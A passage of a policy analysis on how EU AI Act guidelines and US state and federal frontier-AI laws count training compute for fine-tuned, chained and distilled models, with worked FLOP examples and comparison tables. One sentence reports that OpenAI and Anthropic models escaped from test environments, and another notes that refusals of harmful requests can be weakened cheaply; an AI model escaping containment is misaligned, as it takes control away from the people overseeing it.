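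The Commission could dispute this reading. Its criterion is only indicative and requires a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission could argue that taking a model over 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk. A court might go further and hold that a company that develops a modified model and sells it under its own name is a provider under the Act, whatever the guidelines suggest. Still, the plain text of the guidelines favours the modifier. They automatically treat a modified model as high-impact only when the original was already classified that way, and they do not otherwise address modifications that take a model over the threshold.

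If the modifier added 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would become the provider of a model trained with 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP in total and would probably take on the full systemic-risk duties at once. A run 7 per cent larger would therefore take it from no duties to the heaviest ones. The permitted error is larger than 7 per cent. If the base figure is off by 30 per cent, a third of it could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so an honest estimate could put the modifier on either side of the one-third threshold.

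Several companies can also modify a model in succession. For example, one develops a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three others each add 1.8 × 10^24, bringing the total to 7.8, 9.6 and finally 11.4 × 10^24. No company adds as much as a third of the first model's compute (2 × 10^24) or a third of the compute of the model it received. The Commission does not discuss repeated modification, nor does it instruct a later company to include its predecessors' additions when checking whether it has reached the one-third threshold.

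For a larger addition, the result would depend on which model counts as the original. A second company adding 2.3 × 10^24 would exceed a third of the first developer's compute but not a third of the 7.8 × 10^24 behind the model it downloaded. The second comparison seems more natural, because the downloaded model is the one being modified. On that reading, each modification raises the threshold for the next, and the compute behind a model can grow by nearly a third at every step without any company crossing it, or about 2.4 times over three steps. Splitting one project between related companies would work less well as a way around the rule, because work done on another company's behalf counts as that company's own.

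The one-third rule does apply to companies that do most of the training themselves, as Cursor says it did for Composer 2. Based on Epoch AI's compute estimate for the base model, Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the rule's threshold. If Cursor's reported share of compute was measured in FLOP, it should have notified the Commission when it offered the model in the EU, unless it could show that Composer 2 lacks high-impact capabilities.

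### The April 2025 draft and the case for a third

The consultation draft of April 2025 would have covered many more modifiers. It set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP and presumed that a modifier became a provider if it used more than a third of that (about 3.3 × 10^21), whatever the size of the original model. Even the lowest estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning is nearly twice that amount. The Commission raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold in the final version, explaining that the smaller models in its earlier examples came from universities and non-profit research groups and were not, in its view, representative of the models the Act should cover.

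The draft set its threshold too low. DeepScaleR, a reasoning model that cost about $4,500 to train, would have come close to the threshold or crossed it, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. The final rule excludes such projects and nearly all other modifiers. In its published questions and answers, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and presents this as support for innovation.

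The Commission's reasons for the rule show why a modification that uses a third of the original compute deserves attention, but not why a smaller one can be ignored. Post-training that adds only a few per cent to the compute can greatly improve a model, and weakening its refusal of harmful requests takes even less. The Commission accepts that few current modifications meet its criterion and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time. Composer 2 supports this expectation for one well-funded company, but the criterion still misses modifications that matter despite using little compute.

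The better defence of the one-third threshold is that it spares small developers a burden, but the duties of an ordinary modifier are light, which weakens this defence. A company that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on reinforcement learning could describe its changes and list its data without much trouble. The Commission has a stronger answer for models with systemic risk. It treats changes above the threshold as the unforeseeable ones, which implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes in its own risk assessment. This answer doesn't cover derivatives of strong models that were trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations, because the original developers of those models don't have to make such an assessment.

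### Disputes over the 10^25 threshold

Most public criticism has concerned the systemic-risk threshold itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who worries about catastrophic risks, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

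The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. Raising it would also loosen the rules for derivatives. A threshold of 10^26 would lift the fallback for modifiers of systemic-risk models to 3.3 × 10^25, and would let the total compute across a chain of companies grow ten times as large before it reached the threshold.

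A provider whose model is above the threshold can already contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results as evidence. This argument gets easier to make for a given model as the leading models improve. The provider bears the burden of proof, however, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risk they are meant to control.

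### Designation below the threshold

The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold for the presumption. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include compute, benchmark results and the number of users. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it.

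Designation is the main way the EU could reach a strong student model, since it depends on what the model can do, regardless of whose compute it rests on. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with compute below the threshold, is the kind of model the presumption misses. The Commission would still need evidence, either from evaluating the model or from published scores, and the leading models would probably have improved by the time it finished.

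A designated provider's new duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, in which case the duties date back to when the model met the condition and the provider risks a fine. If a modifier adds just under a third, designation would raise the earlier problem that the modified model may have no provider to carry the duties.

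The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists the classification of models among their subjects. At their meeting of 23 November, they discussed evaluations and risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no qualified alert or designation.

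### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

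One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, Chinese companies among them. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the second set. As described, neither set covers how companies counted their compute. But only a provider has to publish a training summary, so a company that built on another company's model might have to show that it stayed under the one-third threshold.

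Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, after their models had escaped from test environments. The scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for fines, under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period within which it must act, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Critics think enforcement is too slow and short of resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

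The amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but does not appear to have published a revision by December 2026.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to their whole lifecycle. They include DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's first Qwen3 models, which anyone in the EU could download before the 2025 date. If a different company now modifies one of them and crosses the one-third threshold, it would be placing a new model on the market and would apparently have to comply from the start.

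## How American rules treat fine-tuned and distilled models

American rules for advanced models generally begin at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and Congress is considering a similar one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 6 per cent of the threshold amount and GPT-5 about two-thirds. Few companies that modify or distil a model will reach 10^26 with their own computing, so the rules will cover most of them only if some of the earlier computing also counts.

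### Three rules that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government on models above this threshold, but had no provision for models built on other models. While it was in force, Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that distillation and merging could undermine compute thresholds.

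In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, often called the AI diffusion rule, that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. It also exempted private derivatives of published models unless the further training was large compared with the original training. This made sense because a foreign buyer could already download the original, and a lightly modified copy would add little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

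California came closest to regulating derivatives directly with SB 1047, a bill that its legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis written before the final vote, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one created by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a covered model fine-tuned with less than that counted as a "covered model derivative" rather than a new covered model.

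The second threshold was 30 per cent of the first, close to the EU's one-third for modifiers, but it was a fixed amount that did not scale with the base model's compute. If the base had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, further training with 3 per cent of that compute would have reached it. The threshold also applied only when the base was itself a covered model. By Cursor's percentages and Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to make Composer 2.5. That is above the second threshold, but Composer 2.5 would have fallen outside the bill because its base used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to be a covered model. A student model with its own new weights would have fallen outside too, because it is not made by fine-tuning its teacher.

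### Whose computing California counts

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total must include the original training run, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

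Under this wording, a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its own project into stages. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Once a model has passed the threshold, every version its developer fine-tunes from it is also a frontier model. But the developer must publish a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" version, and a large developer sets its own criteria for what that means.

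The wording is less clear when one company modifies another's model. The act does not specify who must have carried out the original training run, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations has arguably produced a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the act defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up that used 10^24 operations for fine-tuning falls below that threshold.

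The better reading is that the computing used to train another developer's base model can count towards the new model's total but not towards the modifier's own. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who builds on a model uses the computing behind it, but then everybody who trained a frontier model would meet the extra condition, and it would exclude nobody. The legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

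This leaves a gap like the one in the EU guidelines. If one company trains and publishes a model using 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, yet neither company is a frontier developer. Composer 2 does not fall into this gap, because its estimated total of 2.3 × 10^25 is under a quarter of the threshold.

Distilled models are easier to classify. A student that starts from random weights has an original training run, and its teacher is not a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modified. The act does not mention the computing a teacher uses to write or score the student's data, but counting it would rarely change a model's classification. Even scoring 30 trillion tokens with Llama 4 Behemoth would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the threshold.

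The teacher's training may count if the student inherits the teacher's weights, as DistilBERT did. For example, a company could remove parts of a frontier model and then distil the full model into what remains, which looks like a material modification of a preceding model. Two small models with similar abilities could then have different legal status because their developers chose different starting weights.

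The teacher remains covered even if nobody outside the company uses it. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private and sells only a small student is still a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must manage the risks of using the teacher internally and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The developer can release the student without a transparency report. The act encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

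California's legislators knew that SB 53 left out smaller models. A State Assembly analysis of the bill lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes made in response to opponents. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

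### New York's distillation clause

New York is the only state whose legislature has approved a rule aimed at distilled models. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The 2025 text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered a model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" if the distillation's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition required supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because output alone was enough, the clause could have covered a model trained on a rival's written answers,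 with or without the rival's permission.

The $5 million cost floor would have excluded nearly every distillation run described so far. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 took at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $10,000 of compute. Training Kimi K2.5 on 85 billion tokens of Claude's text would have cost about the same. Heim and Koessler's price is optimistic, but the real price would have to be hundreds of times higher to bring either run over the floor. The definition leaves unclear whether the cost includes the student's pre-training. If it does, the result might differ for Kimi K2.5. At the same price, its whole training run would cost an estimated $4 million, close enough to the floor that the choice of price would decide whether the run passed it.

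Two other conditions narrowed the clause. The teacher had to be a frontier model, so students of R1 would have been exempt however much they cost to train. And Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The clause would mainly have caught a wealthy developer that used a very large teacher throughout a student's pre-training, and would have missed the cheap runs that make distillation a problem for compute thresholds.

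New York's law no longer contains the distillation clause. Hochul signed the 2025 act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's definitions, including the condition that the person must have used the computing power. Cooley confirms that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the dollar-cost threshold. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

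Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The quoted passage does not single out distillation, but the distillation clause was open to the same objection. Developers would have had to judge whether a student model's abilities were similar to its teacher's, and the definition included no test for this.

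The New York text, unlike California's, defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois uses the same words. If two companies agreed in advance that one would train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other would add 2 × 10^25, New York could treat them as one developer that had crossed the threshold. The definition would not cover a company that downloads a stranger's model.

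### Illinois and the revenue test

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies have another year before the safety framework and audit requirements begin.

Illinois uses a compute test to decide whether a company is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. California and New York use the same revenue threshold.

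| Duty in Illinois | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | No | Yes, from 2027 |

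The revenue test therefore cannot bring a derivative under the law. A company with $10 billion in revenue that has trained only small models has no duties, while a start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has the lighter duties. The audits are the main difference from the other two states, but they check compliance for frontier models, so an auditor has no duty to examine a small student model distilled from one.

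A start-up that fine-tunes an open model has slightly less certainty in Illinois than in California. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the bill became law, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It lacks California's phrase about the computing power that the person has used. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the final act's computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

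Illinois officials could argue that a start-up that fine-tunes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations has itself used enough computing to have trained a frontier model. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they took much of the act from California's. The word "using" in the act also most naturally refers to the start-up's own computers. If the argument succeeded, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

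### Federal law up to December 2026

Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), no federal attempt to override those laws has been a statute. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to offer what Mollenkamp describes as voluntary reviews of new frontier models.

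The closest thing to a federal definition is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the 10^26 threshold and almost the same aggregation wording as California, but has no distillation clause. Its definition of a frontier developer is close to Illinois's and leaves the same uncertainty about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

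California counts "material" modifications, while the federal bill counts any "substantial modification." The bill defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes may require no training, so the definition is poorly suited to a rule that adds up compute. The bill would have the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security write detailed criteria within 180 days.

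The federal size test also differs from the states'. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. This would cover a heavily funded company with few customers, which avoids the heavier duties under the states' revenue test. Spending on fine-tuning counts towards the $1 billion, but a company that only modifies other people's models would still have to meet the compute test first.

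The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26-operation threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but these can make it cheaper to train an equally dangerous model, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. If a student model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations became as dangerous as a frontier model, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law by changing the threshold.

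Trahan is now rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. A state could probably revive New York's distillation clause under the outline, but might be unable to under the original bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

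### Three kinds of derived model

The table applies each text to three cases. In each, the developer uses fewer than 10^26 operations of its own on the new model, and the student models start from new weights. The answers are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Rule | Status | Large developer's small distilled model | Start-up's fine-tune of an open model | Student of a rival's closed model |
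|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | No | Only if the base was covered and the start-up added at least 3 × 10^25 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced March 2026 | Yes, if the teacher was a frontier model and distillation cost over $5 million | Almost certainly not, because of the $100 million spending test | Yes, on the same cost and teacher conditions, if the developer met the spending test |
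| California SB 53 | In force | No, though the teacher may be covered | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | No, though the teacher may be covered | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | No, though the teacher may be covered | Probably not; the wording leaves some doubt | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pending | No, though the teacher may be covered | Probably not; the wording leaves some doubt | No |

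A company that switches from modifying models to training its own would quickly come under these laws. If Cursor's planned model takes ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5, it will use about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

### How the definitions could change

California and New York both have ways to revisit these choices. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. In New York, the state office that administers the RAISE Act must report every year from 2028 and can recommend amendments.

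California's department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check whether it applies. A clause on distilled models would do poorly on all three. A start-up that buys answers from a closed model usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train the teacher, and outsiders cannot identify the teacher from the student's weights. Counting the compute used to train an open-weight base model would be much easier, because the developer modifying it knows which model it downloaded and can often estimate that compute.

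## Whether a model should inherit its parents' compute

European and American rules generally add the compute used to train a base model to the total for any model built on it, even when the new model's developer has no duties under those rules. They do not add the compute used to train a teacher model. Some researchers call this a loophole, because a student's abilities can depend on its teacher as much as a derivative's depend on its base. Others doubt that anyone could count a teacher's compute sensibly, or that a larger total would help much in judging the student.

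### One student, four totals

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight base model with 30 billion parameters, which another developer pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. It buys a million reasoning traces, averaging 8,000 tokens each, from the owner of a closed model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. Then it fine-tunes the base on those traces, going through them three times. The usual formulas give:

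pre-training the base = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

fine-tuning the student = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 3 × (8 × 10^9) = 4.3 × 10^21

writing the traces = 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^21

| Computation included | FLOP added | Running total | Thresholds newly crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 4.3 × 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^21 | None |
| Writing the traces | 3.2 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^21 | None |
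| Pre-training the base | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | EU general-purpose (10^23); lowest proposed treaty limit (10^24) |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | EU systemic risk (10^25) |

The model is the same in every row, but the largest total is about 12,000 times the smallest. The teacher accounts for 95 per cent of the final figure, so a rule that adds the teacher's compute in practice gives the student the same legal status as its teacher. Once the base model's compute is included, fine-tuning and trace-writing barely change the total, although they are the only steps that separate the student from a model anyone can download. No row reaches the American threshold of 10^26, because the teacher used only half that much.

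### Proposals for what to count

The narrowest count comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which train the largest models. Its *Issue Brief* recommends that developers leave out operations repeated only to save memory, and the training of versions they discard. If they join several separately trained models and train the result further, they would count all the computation as one model's. If several variants of one base exceed a threshold, they would report only the best variant in each six-month period. The brief does not mention teacher models, so the example student's total would be 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

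The Forum ignores discarded versions because information from them is not explicitly included in the final model. That reason does not apply to a teacher, whose outputs are the student's training data. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, learned from Llama 4 Behemoth's probabilities on most of its training data, so by the Forum's reasoning Behemoth's training compute belongs in Maverick's total. This holds even though Meta reportedly abandoned Behemoth before release, and a developer in its position could call such a model a discarded version.

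In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose counting everything a project used, including the training of a teacher model, with two exceptions. The first is work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers don't cut safety work to stay under a threshold. The second is the cost and compute behind open resources that already existed, such as another company's published weights. They accept reasonable estimates but want developers to itemise what they counted.

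If open resources are exempt, a developer could avoid counting its teacher's compute by publishing the teacher the day before training a student on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would therefore still count whatever the developer released recently, for example within the past six months. Six months is defensible because the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average, so by the time the exemption applies, competitors can probably download something about as good.

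Their scheme makes the total depend heavily on who owns the parents. In the example, the company may leave out the downloaded base but, at least on a literal reading, not the closed teacher, so the total is 5.0 × 10^25. If the teacher's weights had been public for a year, the total would fall to 7.5 × 10^21, nearly 7,000 times less, though the student's abilities would be identical. The count therefore makes more sense as a measure of how much a project adds to what the public can already obtain than as a measure of capability. That addition is closer to what a regulator can still influence.

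A third group of proposals changes the thresholds as well as the count. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) while President Biden's executive order was in force and before the European Commission published its guidelines. One of their remedies for distillation would cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. The other would lower the threshold about tenfold for any model trained with the help of an existing one, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Either remedy would bring the example student under the EU's systemic-risk rules but leave it outside the American rules.

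The factor of ten is a rough choice. One of their examples, TinyBERT, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student does not necessarily perform as well, as the Qwen3 students' scores showed. Their chart of distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance shows a saving of 60 per cent, a factor of 2.5. They also cite a student trained with 50 times less compute than its teacher, and reinforcement-learning agents that matched older agents with 10 to 15 times less compute by reusing them. A lower threshold would also soon apply to most models, because so many developers now train on some model-written text. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 would exceed 10^24.

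For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the added compute only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from the Chinchilla scaling law. Random variation in a model's loss is about 1 per cent, so they treat an improvement of 2 per cent as the smallest they can detect with confidence. Under the scaling law, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute,

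or 14.4 per cent more. They would add up successive rounds of fine-tuning before applying the test. That would close the gap that a chain of modifiers can exploit in the EU's one-third rule.

But the derivation assumes that a FLOP of fine-tuning improves a model as much as a FLOP of pre-training. The o1 comparison in the joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers is evidence against this, and no single percentage is likely to separate important changes from trivial ones. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no more than about 2 per cent of its base's compute and the example student's fine-tuning used 0.16 per cent, so both would fall far below the 15 per cent threshold.

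The same article identifies three amounts of compute behind a distilled model, which are those used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to generate the teacher's outputs. Current policies typically count only the first. The article does not conclude that adding the other two would fix the measure, because researchers poorly understand how much each contributes and how they interact. For the example student, a total of 5.3 × 10^25 would be more complete than 2.7 × 10^24 but might be no better at predicting what the model can do.

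The table applies the rules and proposals to the example, in which the base is open and the teacher closed.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Total (FLOP) | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Base, fine-tuning and private traces | 2.7 × 10^24 | No systemic-risk presumption; the company is not a provider |
| California, New York and Illinois | At most the base and the fine-tuning | 2.7 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model |
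| Frontier Model Forum | Base and fine-tuning | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Fine-tuning, traces and closed teacher | 5.0 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher rule | Whether the teacher is above the threshold | 5 × 10^25 | Covered in the EU only |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, lower threshold | Base and fine-tuning | 2.7 × 10^24 | Covered in the EU only |

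### Counting each run once

Casper, Bailey and Schreier use DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what a published compute total can leave out, and DeepSeek's own reports support them on the omission. The total in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the model's official training but not earlier research and experiments, and it includes only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. DeepSeek generated V3's reasoning data with an internal R1 model. It then trained expert models for fields such as mathematics and code on a mixture of R1's answers and ordinary ones, and fine-tuned V3 on the experts' best outputs. The itemised total lists neither the internal R1 nor the experts.

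*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained the published R1 on V3's own base model. If the internal R1 used as the teacher had the same base, the two models shared nearly all their pre-training, and V3's total already includes most of the teacher's compute. The missing part would be the reasoning training, which took 147,000 GPU-hours for the published R1 models, including the creation of fine-tuning data.

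| Method | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 as DeepSeek reported it | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| V3 plus R1's reasoning training, each run counted once | 2.935 million | $5.9 million |
| V3's total plus R1's total | 5.718 million | $11.4 million |

Counting the teacher properly therefore adds about 5 per cent, whereas adding the two models' totals would double the figure by counting one pre-training run twice. These figures rest on two assumptions, because the V3 report does not identify the internal R1's base model or its training compute. If DeepSeek built it on an older model, that model's pre-training is missing from the count too. The omission could also be larger because the compute used for the expert models is unknown.

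A rule that told developers to add the teacher's compute total to the student's would also fail for these two models. V3 learned from an earlier R1 model, and the published R1 then learned from V3. DeepSeek took R1's non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning data and used V3 to tidy up some of the reasoning in R1's first stage. If each model's total includes the other's, the sum never ends. Listing the training runs in the order they happened and counting each one once removes the loop, because the R1 model that V3 learned from came before the published R1.

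People sometimes also use "double counting" to mean that ten students of one teacher would each be assigned the teacher's full 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is harmless when classifying models one at a time, because sharing a teacher need not make any student less capable. It would matter only when adding up a country's total compute.

Epoch AI already follows a workable convention in its model database. It counts the pre-training of any base model used as a component, and records fine-tuning separately. Its totals leave out synthetic data generation, as it notes in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind. So a model's total includes the compute used to train the weights it started from, but not the compute used to generate outputs it was trained on.

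### Teachers that outsiders cannot measure

A company that buys traces from a closed model usually has neither the chip records nor the parameter count it would need to estimate the teacher's compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research service, notes difficulties with estimating compute from either one, and with verifying declared and undeclared runs.

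This is less damaging than it may seem, because a rule can depend on whether the teacher crossed a threshold, regardless of by how much. The first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose works this way. The AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which even a small company developing a student could check. The list would miss teachers that never reached the EU market, and a company could claim not to have noticed an update.

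Concealment is the harder problem, because a student's weights do not reveal its teacher, and a developer that trained on a rival's answers in breach of contract has good reason to hide it. Itemised accounts would help only where a regulator can demand the underlying records, as the AI Office now can. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude would probably not report it themselves. A rule that counts the teacher's compute would therefore work best where a company distils its own model, because the company knows exactly how much compute the teacher used and holds the records of both runs.

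In-house distillation is also where the rule would be most useful. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the compute threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student that stays below the threshold. They add that the success of this route depends on whether regulators check models used only internally. California's law already applies to a developer with such a teacher, but not to the student.

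### Long chains and text already on the web

If a student inherits from its teacher, it presumably inherits from the teacher's teacher as well. DeepSeek's V3 again shows how quickly a chain grows, since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers from which V3 learned creative writing and simple question-answering. Critics might expect the total to grow without limit, but it usually doesn't. Suppose each model learns from one made a year earlier, and training compute grows 4.4 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The total for the newest model is then

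1 + 1/4.4 + 1/4.4² + 1/4.4³ + … = 1.29

times its own compute. All its ancestors together add 29 per cent, and most of that comes from the immediate parent.

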